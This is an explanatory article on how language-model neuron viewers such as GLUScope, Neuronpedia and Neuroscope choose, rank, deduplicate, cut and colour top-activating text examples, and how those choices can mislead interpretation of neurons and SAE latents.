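# How language-model neuron viewers select, cut and colour text examples, and what this does to interpretation

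## How a neuron viewer turns activations into a page of examples

A neuron viewer is a web page that shows the passages of text on which one small component of a language model was most active. Readers look for what the passages have in common and take that as a guide to what the component responds to. If every top passage names a river, the component probably has something to do with rivers. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), whose paper *GLUScope* presents their own viewer, think studying components through the texts that activate them is possibly the most frequent approach to analysing neurons.

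The main readers of these pages are researchers who study how models work internally. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for instance, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly from their top passages, then used those neurons to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Language models also read the examples to label components, because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many to label by hand. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts such pages, covers 8.6 million neurons from nine models, according to a November 2026 entry in its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Neuronpedia says it began in the summer of 2023 with the neurons of one small model, GPT2-Small.

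### Tokens, neurons and latents

A language model receives text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. For each token in a sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the model holds a vector, typically of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream at that position. Most layers contain an attention block, which copies information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

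An MLP neuron is one hidden number inside the MLP. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define it as a unit in the MLP's intermediate layer whose output is a single number, the activation. In older models such as GPT-2, the model multiplies the residual vector rₜ at position t by the neuron's input weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve φ:

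aₜ = φ(w_in · rₜ)

The MLP then adds aₜ times a fixed output vector, which belongs to that neuron, to the residual stream, where later layers can use it. Many recent models have gated neurons instead, whose activation is the product of two factors:

aₜ = Swish(w_gate · rₜ) × (w_in · rₜ), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

A gated activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so whoever builds a viewer has to decide which number to rank by. Gerstner and Schütze keep separate lists for the four combinations of signs that w_gate · rₜ and w_in · rₜ can take. For example, for one neuron in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B, they found no obvious pattern in the strongest examples where both were positive. The top one fell on "door" and the next on the end of "volcanoes". Both were negative about 17% of the time, and in those examples "again" was often the next word or at least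 a plausible one, a pattern that a list of the largest positive activations would have missed.

Many neurons fire on several kinds of text that seem to have nothing to do with each other. That was one of three reasons why the field moved away from neurons, according to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. What largely replaced them was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the residual vectors of the first. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, write its standard form as follows, with r for the residual vector:

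h = ReLU(W_E r + b_E)

r̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector h usually has more entries than r, and r̂ is the attempt to rebuild r from it. Training penalises both the squared difference between r and r̂ and the total size of h, weighted by a constant λ:

loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The penalty on h pushes most entries of h to zero at any token. Each entry is a latent, and its value at a token is its activation. In the autumn of 2026 several groups, including Shone and Dunlap, argued for a return to neurons, so viewers now show both neurons and latents.

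A neuron and a latent each give one number per token, so the difference between them hardly matters in a viewer. The word "unit" covers both. A unit's activation at position t is a(x₁, …, xₜ), a function of the tokens up to and including xₜ.

### From a corpus to a page

Take an invented latent that is active on chess pieces, and an invented passage in which, for simplicity, every word is one token:

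```
position      1     2     3     4      5     6     7     8
token         She   took  up    chess  in    May   .     On
activation    0.0   0.0   0.0   1.2    0.0   0.0   0.0   0.0

position      9       10    11    12    13     14    15    16    17
token         Sunday  she   lost  her   queen  to    a     pawn  .
activation    0.0     0.0   0.6   0.3   6.8    0.4   0.0   4.1   0.0
```

The tool starts from a corpus, a large body of text, and cuts it into sequences of limited length. Gerstner and Schütze took a random part of Dolma, a public collection of training text, and kept at most 1,024 tokens of each document. This gave them 45,734 texts and just over 20 million tokens.

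Next, the tool runs the model over each sequence and records the unit's activation at every token, which yields the row of numbers above. Storing every activation for every unit is rarely practical. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Running it on 20 million tokens would produce about six trillion activations. A viewer needs only a short list of the best sequences for each unit.

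The tool scores each sequence, usually by its highest activation (max-pooling), and lists those with the highest scores. The chess passage scores 6.8, its activation on "queen". If only two other sequences in the corpus score higher, at 7.4 and 7.1, the passage ranks third among the unit's top examples. GLUScope keeps sixteen texts per list and includes each text only once, however many high activations it contains.

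A full sequence may run to a thousand tokens, too long for a page that has to show many of them. So the tool cuts out a snippet around the peak. Suppose it takes three tokens before the peak and one after. What remains of the passage is:

> she lost her **queen** to

The viewer then colours each token by its activation. On a scale from white at 0 to full colour at 6.8, "queen" is dark, "lost" has 9% of the colour and "to" has 6%, which looks nearly white on most screens. GLUScope shows the exact value when the reader hovers over a token. Neuronpedia's pages also show information such as which output tokens the unit most promotes and how often it is active.

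Someone who sees this snippet among others like it could reasonably guess that the unit responds to royalty, or perhaps to bereavement. They would need luck to guess the correct answer, chess, because the word that would make it clear was nine tokens before the peak, and the tool cut it off.

### What can influence the number at the peak

In GPT-style models, attention is causal, meaning that the computation at position t can use only positions 1 to t. The restriction exists because the models learn to predict each next token during training, which would be pointless if that token were already among the inputs.

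The rule holds however many layers the model has. Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on the token at t and its place in the sequence. An attention block adds a mixture of vectors from positions up to t, each of which depends only on tokens up to its own position. An MLP adds something computed from the vector at t alone. No step brings in a later token, so the activation can be written as a(x₁, …, xₜ). Replacing "pawn" with "wasp" in the invented passage therefore leaves the number under "queen" at 6.8.

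Earlier text can affect the activation of a neuron or a latent, even though the unit takes its input from the vector at one position. By the time the model computes the unit's activation at "queen", an earlier attention block may have copied information from "chess", at position 4, into the vector at position 13, so the unit can respond to the combination of the two. If the opening were "She took up beekeeping in May" instead (beekeepers also lose queens), the activation at "queen" might fall from 6.8 to 0.5, although the snippet would be the same word for word. The two words are nine tokens apart here, but they could be nine hundred apart as long as the model received both in one sequence.

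Text after the peak can help the reader, even though it cannot have caused the activation. If the snippet had run two tokens further, to "pawn", the reader would have dropped the royalty guess at once. GLUScope shows two tokens after the peak, which is enough for the neuron connected with "again". Its strong activations often fall on "once", so the reader needs to see the next word. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron associated with the Titanic that also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often active just before the word "boat", but the tool had missed this because it took only the preceding text into account. In both cases, earlier words made "again" or "boat" likely, and the neuron took part in the model's prediction of that word.

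The causal rule does not hold for every language model. In bidirectional models such as BERT, each position attends to the whole sequence, so the activation at t is a function of x₁, …, x_T, and words on either side of the peak can drive it. The rule also fails for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in a partly masked sequence over many steps. Wang and colleagues note that researchers collect activations from ordinary models on fully visible text under a causal mask, whereas each pass of a diffusion model depends on the whole sequence and on which tokens are masked. The same word in the same sentence can therefore have different activations from one pass to the next, and a viewer that showed only the words would leave out part of the input. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs both ways, on masked positions and on unmasked positions.

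### The three windows and the driving context

A top example involves three stretches of text, normally nested, and a reader looking at a page of examples can easily mistake the smallest for the largest.

The computation window is the sequence of tokens the model was given when the tool recorded the activation. For the invented passage, it is positions 1 to 17. The stored sequence is what the tool keeps of that window, say positions 8 to 17, from "On Sunday" to the end. The snippet is what the page shows by default, here positions 10 to 14.

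The driving context is the set of earlier tokens whose removal or replacement changes the unit's activation at the peak token, so it depends on the model's behaviour and not on any tool setting. In the passage, it is the word "chess". To find it, an experimenter has to edit the text, run the model again and compare the activations. Almost any edit changes the activation a little, so the experimenter also has to choose how large a change counts. The colours can't replace this experiment, because they mark where the unit was active. The page doesn't show "chess", which has an activation of 1.2 and would be only faintly tinted if it appeared. "Pawn", with 4.1, would stand out even though it had no influence on the peak. Neuronpedia lets readers run a unit on their own text because, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, top examples can be misleading.

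If a unit is active on the token "queen" in any surroundings, the tool can cut those surroundings without removing anything that drives the activation. Other units depend on the word or two before the peak, which almost any snippet will include. A snippet may leave out driving context that lies further back. If that context is still inside the stored sequence, a reader can find it by expanding the example. If it is outside the stored sequence too, as "chess" is here, the reader would have to trace the passage back to the corpus.

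Text before the computation window cannot affect a recorded activation, because the model never received it. On one Neuronpedia page for a unit of Qwen3-4B, the examples come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, so an activation there can reflect at most 127 earlier tokens. If a unit needs a longer run of text, its page will show whatever weaker or accidental responses 128 tokens can produce, and the examples will look as complete as any others.

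Suppose a unit in a causal model has its peak activation at position p, and the snippet begins b tokens earlier. The snippet shows all the context that drove the activation only if that context lies entirely between p − b and p. The person who builds the viewer picks b, usually once for all units, but how far back that context reaches depends on the unit and the passage, and the page does not normally report it.

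## Ranking passages by their peak and removing duplicates

A corpus may hold tens of thousands of sequences, but a page has room for perhaps twenty per unit. The tool therefore needs a way to score each sequence and a rule for handling duplicates. Both choices affect what a reader concludes, though the page often doesn't show what they were.

### The highest activation or the average

Max-pooling, the usual choice, gives a sequence x = (x₁, …, x_T) the score

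s_max(x) = max over t of a(x₁, …, xₜ)

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used this rule to find examples for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For each neuron, a text of 95 tokens gives 95 activations, one for each prefix. The largest is the text's score, and the highest-scoring texts become the neuron's examples.

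The obvious alternative is to average over the sequence:

s_mean(x) = (1/T) × Σₜ a(x₁, …, xₜ)

The two rules can disagree badly. Take two invented passages of 128 tokens each:

| Passage | Activations | s_max | s_mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one token at 9.0, the rest at 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 / 128 = 0.07 |
| B | 100 tokens at 6.0, the rest at 0 | 6.0 | 600 / 128 = 4.69 |

Max-pooling puts A first. The mean puts B first, with a score 67 times as high.

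Whether to rank passages by mean or by peak activation depends on the unit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer model. Some of the latents stayed active through a whole stretch of text, such as a DNA sequence. The mean suits these latents because it ranks a page full of DNA above a news story that quotes one short sequence. Other latents were active on one word in one setting, such as "the" in mathematical prose. For these, the mean mostly reflects how often the word occurs. A paragraph with nine instances of "the" at an activation of 3.0 would outrank a paragraph of the same length with one instance at 9.0.

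Max-pooling fails less badly than averaging. A DNA passage contains many strongly activating tokens, so DNA will probably fill the latent's top list under either rule. Max-pooling hides only whether the latent was active for a hundred tokens or for one, and even that may be visible in the snippet. Averaging can push the best examples of a briefly responding unit off the list. The drawback of max-pooling is that the score depends on a single token, so one freak activation can put a passage at the top.

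### How sequence length changes the ranking

Under max-pooling, a long sequence has more chances to score highly. Suppose each token independently has a probability p = 0.001 of exceeding some threshold. The probability that a sequence of L tokens contains at least one such hit is

P(L) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

| L (tokens) | P(L) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 128 | 12.0% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% |

If a corpus mixes short and long texts, the long ones take a disproportionate number of the top places. Texts in the corpus that Gerstner and Schütze used average only about 440 tokens, so many must be much shorter than the limit of 1,024. A 64-token text is about a tenth as likely as a full-length one to take a top place. Ranking by the mean has the opposite bias, against brief responses in long texts. A single activation of 9.0 averages 0.14 over 64 tokens and 0.009 over 1,024.

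Sequences of equal length remove this unfairness. For one set of latents in GPT2-Small, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. The length still matters because a tool that scores whole sequences normally lists each sequence only once, at its peak, and drops the other hits.

Ranking passages by their peak keeps only the strongest hit in each sequence, so it drops more hits when sequences are longer. If each token has probability p = 0.001 of being a hit, a corpus of 1,024,000 tokens should contain about 1,024 hits. If the corpus is cut into 16,000 sequences of 64 tokens, about 992 sequences contain at least one hit, so about 3% of the hits are dropped because a stronger one is in the same sequence. If it is cut into 1,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 641 sequences contain a hit, and the loss rises to 37%.

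Real activations are not independent. A text that mentions one chess piece, for example, will probably mention others. Fewer sequences therefore contain a hit than the formula predicts, but those that do tend to contain several, so an even larger share of hits is dropped. In the chess passage from the previous section, "pawn" has an activation of 4.1 but gets no entry of its own because "queen" has 6.8. The loss there is small, since the two words are three tokens apart and a slightly longer snippet would show both. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the second hit could be several paragraphs away and concern a different subject.

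The choice of corpus can matter more than how the tool divides it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the same unit's top examples showed different patterns when they came from different corpora.

### Weaker activations

A list of the highest peaks shows only the top of the unit's range. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to respond to a single thing in their top examples but respond to several things at weaker activations. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If one of these produced slightly higher peaks than the rest, it could fill all twenty places in the list.

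Latents have a weaker form of the same problem. One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounted for 98% of the tokens where the latent's activation was above 5, but only 25% of those where it was barely active. A reader of the top examples would correctly learn what strong activations mean, but not that this description fails for most of the weak ones.

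Bricken and colleagues instead sampled from the whole range of activations. They divided the range from 0 to the unit's maximum activation into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from each. On their feature pages, "subsample interval 0" holds the strongest examples, and in "subsample interval 5" the activation on the middle token is about half as high. They also used intervals in their main human evaluation. One of them rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. Intervals with stronger activations fitted a latent's overall interpretation better than those with weaker ones.

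Choosing examples from equal intervals also introduces a bias, because it over-represents strong activations. Suppose a unit has a maximum of 11.0 and is active on 10,000 tokens in the corpus, with 9,000 of these activations below 1.0 and only four above 10.0. A page with up to five examples per interval would show all four of the strongest and five of the 9,000 weakest. A reader who gave each group equal attention would think the unit usually activates at medium strength or above, although 90% of its activations are below 1.0.

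The main alternative is to form groups with equal numbers of activations. With ten such groups, nine would lie entirely below 1.0 and the last would run from 1.0 to 11.0. This fairly represents what the unit usually does, but almost all the examples on the page would show faint activations. A compromise is to use groups of unequal size. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the neuron viewer in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger shows examples from ranges such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50% of activations.

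The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues against equal intervals, using the example of a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The post accepts that very high activations correspond to the bridge. But by its rough reading of Anthropic's graph, these are under 10% of the latent's activations, and the median activation falls on text that Anthropic's automated rating counted as irrelevant to the bridge. The post proposes printing the share of activations in each interval next to that interval. This seems hard to object to, since the tool has to count them anyway.

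A commenter on the post replied that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Bricken and colleagues similarly argue that in their one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. That is a good reason to care more about a strong activation than a weak one, but there may be far more weak ones. If the 9,000 weak activations in the invented unit above average 0.3 and the other 1,000 average 4.0, the weak ones still account for 2,700 of the 6,700 total, or 40%. Choi and colleagues, who kept only the top examples, say the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on lower activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

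### Negative activations and GLUScope's four lists

Showing only the passages with the highest activations can leave out a great deal about a gated neuron, because its activation can also be negative. This isn't a problem for an SAE latent with a ReLU, which can't be negative. Choi and colleagues keep one list of the most positive passages and another of the most negative. For one neuron, the negative list included passages about Portland, Puget Sound and new homes in Kent, Washington, while the positive list included passages about the eastern Sierra and beers from the east coast. They gave the pair the heading "West/East coast". Either list alone would suggest that the neuron responds to a single region, so readers need both to see the contrast.

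Two lists may still be too few. A gated activation is a product, so it is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, which is why GLUScope has four lists. For the neuron connected with "again", Gerstner and Schütze report activations from −5.12 to 3.48. Activations in the interpretable cases, where both factors are negative, never exceed 1.58.

They are small because Swish(z) dips only to about −0.28 as z falls below zero, then rises back towards zero. When both factors are negative, the activation can therefore be at most 0.28 × |w_in · rₜ|, and even an activation of 1.58 requires w_in · rₜ to be −5.7 or lower. When both factors are positive, there is no such limit, because Swish(z) grows with z. A list of the highest activations will therefore tend to consist mostly of both-positive cases, whatever the neuron does in the rest of its range.

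The most common combination for this neuron, at 67.7%, was a positive gate with a negative w_in · rₜ, which makes the activation negative. The next word in those passages was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Adding a list of the most negative activations would therefore have shown these adverbs, but still not "again".

GLUScope's method makes the page for each neuron much longer. Within each sign combination, it ranks texts by the activation and by three of the numbers used to compute it, and shows sixteen examples for each ranking. A single neuron can have up to 256 examples, and GLUScope has pages for only a few selected neurons.

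### Positions that a tool skips

A tool may also ignore part of every sequence when it looks for peaks. McDougall's *SAE Visualizer* (2024), a code library better known as sae_vis, replicates Anthropic's 2023 pages for other models. Its version history mentions a "buffer" that users can disable from version 0.2.16 onwards. The name suggests a margin at each end of the sequence where the tool doesn't look for peaks, presumably so that every snippet has some text on both sides. The package's page doesn't define the buffer or give its size. The page for Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024), an extended version of sae_vis for larger jobs, doesn't include a buffer in its list of key options. This also matters for readers of Neuronpedia, because a member of its team wrote under the *sae vis announcement post* that Neuronpedia had used sae_vis extensively to generate its pages.

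A margin of five tokens at each end removes 8% of the positions in a 128-token sequence and 1% in a 1,024-token sequence. For most units this hardly matters, because the same kind of text will appear in the middle of some other sequence. But it can greatly change the score of a single passage. The chess passage has 17 tokens, so only positions 6 to 12 would remain. That would exclude "chess", "pawn" and "Queen", which is at position 13, and the passage's score would fall from 6.8 to 0.6, the activation on "lost". If each sequence starts where a document does, a unit that responds only to the opening words of a document would lose all its real examples.

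Ranking can also go wrong if no tokens are skipped. Choi and colleagues put the same 30 tokens before every text, a standard preamble that the chat model expects and that includes the date. In a causal model, activations inside the preamble depend only on the preamble, so they are identical for every text in the corpus. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 12.0 on the first token and never more than 3.0 after it. If the ranking includes the preamble, every text scores 12.0, and the neuron's top examples are whichever texts the sorting procedure happens to put first. A reader who saw the peak token would understand what had happened, but the texts themselves would be an arbitrary sample of the corpus.

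Such neurons do seem to exist in Llama. Choi and colleagues describe one neuron as activating strongly on the marker that opens a text, and they count 109 neurons with at least one description that mentions a special marker. This suggests that they left the preamble's positions in the ranking, although some of these markers also occur later in a conversation.

### A top list for a unit with almost no activation

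Ranking passages by their peak produces a list of top examples even when no passage has a meaningful activation. A page published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shows "MAX = 0.000" under the heading "TOP ACTIVATIONS", followed by twenty snippets that look like any other top examples. The first mentions the Hartzell House Bed & Breakfast, the second cites the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the third is about a Formula One race. Quite a few read like news copy, so a reader who overlooked the maximum could easily settle on "journalism" as the interpretation.

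The unit's activations were tiny but not exactly zero. The page also gives the activation at each token. The highest value in the first snippet is 4.17 × 10⁻¹³, on the ampersand of "Bed & Breakfast", and the highest in the next is 4.07 × 10⁻¹³, on a full stop. Activations this small, with positive and negative values mixed together, are almost certainly rounding errors from a calculation that should give exactly zero.

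The labels in the page's address suggest that the unit is the last of 768 directions from a principal component analysis of GPT-2's internal vectors, taken just after a normalisation step. Principal component analysis sorts directions by how much the data vary along them, so the last direction has the least variation. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of the 768 entries from each entry, so the results always sum to zero. The vectors therefore don't vary at all along the direction that weights all entries equally. If that is the direction on the page, the correct activation is zero on every text, and the tool ranked the passages by errors in the computed values.

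The page's second list, "MIN ACTIVATIONS", does have a theme. Nine of its twenty snippets are runs of consecutive numbers, such as "1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9". Evidently even rounding error can depend on the text in a regular way. A consistent theme is therefore not enough to show that a unit does anything, and the reader also needs to know how large the activations are.

An SAE latent can have an activation of exactly zero on every token. Every sequence then has the same score, so the top list depends only on how the sorting procedure breaks ties. Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of the 4,096 latents in their main autoencoder did not activate on any of 100 million dataset examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups from their analysis.

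Rare latents can mislead more easily, because some of the listed passages are real examples. Neuronpedia's 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens contain 3.1 million tokens in total, so a latent that is active once in a million tokens would be active about three times. If the tool always shows twenty passages, about three will be real examples and the rest will have an activation of zero. The maximum activation may still be high, so it isn't enough to reveal the problem. The reader needs the activation of each example, or at least the number of tokens on which the latent was active.

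### When the same text appears twice

In large collections of web text, licences, cookie notices and error messages appear word for word on thousands of pages. In a causal model, two sequences that are identical up to the peak have the same activation there, apart from rounding, so their scores tie. If one copy of a text reaches the top list, the others normally rank right behind it.

The Apollo Research page contains examples of this. Its second list includes runs of numbers, and three pairs of these snippets are identical. In the first list, one snippet ends "Be the first to be informed" and another starts "be informed of important news". Both probably come from the same website text, either from two copies or from two places in one copy.

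The simplest way to remove repetition is to drop a sequence if its text is identical to one already on the list. This takes little compute and makes no false matches, but it misses copies that differ by even one character, and many copies of a licence differ at least in the year and the name.

Catching near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. One common measure compares runs of consecutive tokens, for example five at a time. It divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number that occur in either text. A text of 100 tokens has 96 five-token runs. If one token in the middle changes, five of the runs change and 91 stay the same, so the similarity is 91 / (96 + 96 − 91) = 0.90, assuming that no run occurs twice. Two unrelated texts would score close to zero. The threshold is a matter of judgement. If it is too low, the rule will also merge texts that merely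 follow the same template, such as weather reports, and the unit might be responding to that template.

Overlap within one document needs a different rule. A tool that ranks single tokens rather than whole sequences may list the same paragraph twice, once for "queen" and once for "pawn". A tool may also cut a long document into overlapping windows, so one word can appear in two sequences. Allowing only one example per document solves both problems, but it also discards every other hit in that document, with the losses worked out above for long sequences.

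The strictest rule allows one example per peak token. If the first passage peaks on "queen", the tool skips all later passages that peak on "queen". The other passages shown might then peak on "rook", "bishop" and "castled", which makes the chess theme much easier to see. But Bricken and colleagues found many latents that were active on only one token and, as far as they could tell, on every instance of it. For a latent like that, the tool shows one passage on which the latent was active and fills the rest of the page with passages on which it was inactive.

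These rules are poorly documented. Gerstner and Schütze state in a footnote that GLUScope gives each text only one place, but this rule doesn't remove copies of a text that are separate entries in the dataset. For image models, OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.visuals* ranks images by their most active patch (a small square of the image) and notes that an image with several such patches can appear more than once. The package pages of sae_vis and *SAEDashboard* give no rule for duplicates, and Choi and colleagues don't mention removing any in their section on choosing examples. A reader of pages made with these tools cannot tell whether twenty different snippets mean that the unit responds to varied text or that the tool removed the copies.

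### Fifteen copies of one licence

Suppose a page shows 20 passages, and 15 of them are copies of the same software licence, each with a peak activation of 8.3 on the word "liable". The right conclusion depends on the passages ranked below these copies.

If the other five places hold a rental contract at 8.1, a ski resort's safety notice at 8.0 and three similar texts, with hundreds more like them further down the ranking, then the unit responds to disclaimers of liability in general. The licence fills three quarters of the page only because the corpus contains many copies of it. A reader who sees it fifteen times will probably describe the unit as a detector for that licence. Removing fourteen copies makes room for fourteen more disclaimers, which make the right description obvious.

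But the next passage after the licence may have an activation of only 1.4, and it and everything below it may be unrelated recipes, football reports and code. In that case the unit responds to one string of words, which the model has probably memorised. Bricken and colleagues report latents that seem to respond to specific long sequences of tokens, and suggest that these may be related to memorisation. For such a unit, the fifteen copies were the best evidence on the page. Once the duplicates are removed, the reader sees one licence followed by nineteen unrelated passages, and may well dismiss the licence as an outlier and the unit as uninterpretable.

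A reader can tell the two cases apart by their activations, which decline slowly from 8.3 to 8.1 and 8.0 in the first case and drop from 8.3 to 1.4 in the second. If a viewer prints the peak activation next to each snippet, a careful reader can therefore correct the second error, even after the viewer has removed the copies. The printed activations help much less with the first error if the copies are still there, because the reader has only five other passages to compare.

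It would be better to merge the copies into one entry and print their number next to it, for example "8.3, 15 copies". The page would then show varied passages and still record the repetition. This requires the tool to store more passages than it shows. If it kept only the top 20 and merged the copies afterwards, six entries would remain, and filling the free places with the next fourteen disclaimers would require running the model over the corpus again.

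## Where the text is cut, and how Neuroscope and other tools do it

After ranking the passages and handling duplicates, a tool has perhaps twenty texts per unit, most of them too long for the page. The computation window, the stored sequence and the snippet each come from a separate cut. The cuts look alike to a reader because the text just starts partway through, but recovering the missing words may take a click, a copy of the corpus or a new run of the model, depending on which cut removed them.

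### How a reader can recover missing text

Readers can expand an example to see text that the page hides, if the page has a control for this. If the tool never saved the text, they have to find the passage in the corpus. This is fairly easy with GLUScope, because Gerstner and Schütze published the corpus and recorded the index of each top example in it. It is harder with a public dataset of top examples for Pythia-12B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. Each entry gives the layer, neuron, rank, activation and sixteen tokens of text, but not the document they came from. A reader would have to search the corpus for those sixteen tokens, which could appear in hundreds of places if they come from a licence or a cookie notice.

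A reader who has the right document still needs to know which part of it the model received. Suppose the tool ran the model on tokens 501 to 628 of a news story, found the peak at token 600 and saved the twenty tokens around it. A reader who looks up the story will probably start with the headline, which had no effect on the recorded activation. If they run the model on the whole story, the activation at token 600 may differ from the recorded one, because the input now includes the first 500 tokens. They have to start at token 501 to reproduce the recorded activation, so a tool that saves the document's address should also save the start of the window.

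The window may also contain text from another document. One of the Pythia-12B examples starts with a closing brace from a piece of code, followed by two end-of-document markers and the heading "Event Hosting and Promotions". A reader who looked up only the event-hosting page would not know that the model's input began with code.

Readers cannot undo a cut in the computation window with any control on the page. If the window for the chess passage had started one token after "chess", the activation on "queen" might have been 0.5, as in the version about beekeeping. The passage would then have dropped out of the top examples. A short window therefore favours passages in which the context that drives the activation is close to the peak.

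How often the driving context falls outside the window depends on the window's length, L, and the distance from the context to the peak, d. If a tool divides the corpus into consecutive windows without regard to content, the peak is equally likely to be at any of the L positions in its window. The context is in the same window if the peak is at position d + 1 or later. The probability of this is

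(L − d) / L for d < L, and 0 for d ≥ L

| Distance to the context, d | L = 16 | L = 128 | L = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tokens | 44% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 tokens | 0% | 22% | 90% |
| 500 tokens | 0% | 0% | 51% |

A large corpus can make up for these losses as long as d, the distance from the context to the peak, is smaller than the window length L. With 128-token windows and a context 100 tokens before the peak, only 22% of the relevant passages keep their context. If the corpus contains a thousand such passages, that leaves about 219, more than enough to fill a page of twenty. If it contains only ten, the page gets about two real examples and eighteen others. If the context is 128 or more tokens before the peak, a larger corpus doesn't help, because no window can contain both.

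### Neuroscope and DeepDecipher

Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda published in 2022, covers 25 language models, including four versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models and a range of small models. It uses long windows. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) describes it as a database that holds, for each neuron, the 20 sequences of 1,024 tokens on which the neuron was most active. A token in such a sequence has, on average, 511.5 tokens before it.

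Neuroscope's corpus depends on the model's training data. According to Garde and colleagues, Nanda ran some models on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and others on 2 billion tokens of the Pile, a mix of many kinds of text. A third group ran on 1.4 billion tokens of web text from C4 and 0.3 billion tokens of Python code. Nine billion tokens make about 8.8 million sequences, so Neuroscope's twenty examples per neuron are the top one in 440,000. GLUScope shows sixteen of 45,734 texts, or about one in 2,900. A neuron's top examples should therefore be more extreme in Neuroscope than in GLUScope, and even less typical of what the neuron does on ordinary text.

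Long sequences help readers interpret neurons such as number 456 in one of the one-layer models. It is active on "the" after "love", in what seem to be comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. A few tokens are enough to show "love the", but the reader needs more text to recognise the blogs. Only an experiment could show whether the blog's subject affects the activation.

Gerstner and Schütze say that Neuroscope keeps up to 2,048 tokens per example, but Garde and colleagues put the limit at 1,024. The higher figure can't be right for the GPT-2 models, which accept at most 1,024 tokens. The Pythia models accept 2,048, so the two papers might be describing different parts of the site, but neither says so.

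Neither paper's account of Neuroscope states how much of a sequence the page shows by default, how to reach the full text, or which numbers appear next to each example. Gerstner and Schütze say only that the site provides little information beyond the top activations.

The default matters less in Neuroscope than it would elsewhere because, according to the figures in *DeepDecipher*, Neuroscope's stored sequences are as long as its computation windows. The data therefore still contains all the text that could have driven an activation. DeepDecipher, a website and programming interface built on Neuroscope's data and two other sources, displays all 1,024 tokens of each example and colours them by activation.

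Twenty sequences of 1,024 tokens come to 20,480 tokens per neuron. If a tool saves every neuron's list separately, it must store 6.3 billion tokens for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, equal to about 70% of the OpenWebText sample. It can avoid most of this storage by saving only each sequence's address in the corpus and fetching the text when someone opens the page.

### Neuronpedia's prompts of 128 tokens

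Neuronpedia initially relied on data and code from OpenAI and data from Neuroscope. Its pages for newer kinds of unit use much shorter windows. One such page describes a transcoder unit for Google's Gemma-2-2B. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The page lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each and, further down the same panel, a context size of 1,024. The page for an SAE latent in layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B gives the same three numbers.

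The panel doesn't define "context size", but it is presumably the length of the SAE's or transcoder's training sequences. If so, most training positions had more text before them than any position on the dashboard does. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, 896 positions (87.5%) have at least 128 tokens before them.

The Llama latent was active on 0.007% of tokens, or about 220 of the 3.1 million in the prompts. None of these has 128 or more earlier tokens, and about 48 have 100 or more if they are spread evenly over the positions. If the latent mostly responds to something that builds up over several hundred tokens, its real rate of activity could be much higher, and its strongest examples could be of a kind that does not appear on the page.

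The number of prompts varies more between pages than the length of the prompts does. Neuronpedia used 32,768 prompts for a latent of Pythia-70M and 24,576 for one of Gemma-2-9B, all 128 tokens long. Gemma-2-9B has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M and can presumably make better use of distant text, but its prompts are the same length.

Longer prompts would not necessarily need much more computing. Splitting the same 3.1 million tokens into 3,072 prompts of 1,024 tokens would take slightly more, because attention would have more positions to compare. But there would be only an eighth as many prompts, so a list that allows one example per prompt would have fewer texts to choose from. The choice of 128 tokens may therefore reflect a preference for variety over context. Short prompts suit a unit that responds to a rare word, but they give too little context for one that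 responds to the plot of a story.

The configuration panel on these pages gives the length of the prompts but not the length of the default snippet. Readers can see at most the 128 tokens of the prompt, even with the full-text setting. A model that writes labels may see even less than a human reader. For example, *np_max-act*, one of Neuronpedia's automatic explanation methods, shows the model 24 tokens around the peak.

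Live testing on Neuronpedia may let readers check the effect of text outside the window. Someone who suspects that a latent depends on distant words could paste in a long passage, note the activation, delete the opening and run it again. This works only if the test accepts a text that long. The examples on the page are also unlikely to give readers a reason to try it, since no token in them has more than 127 tokens before it.

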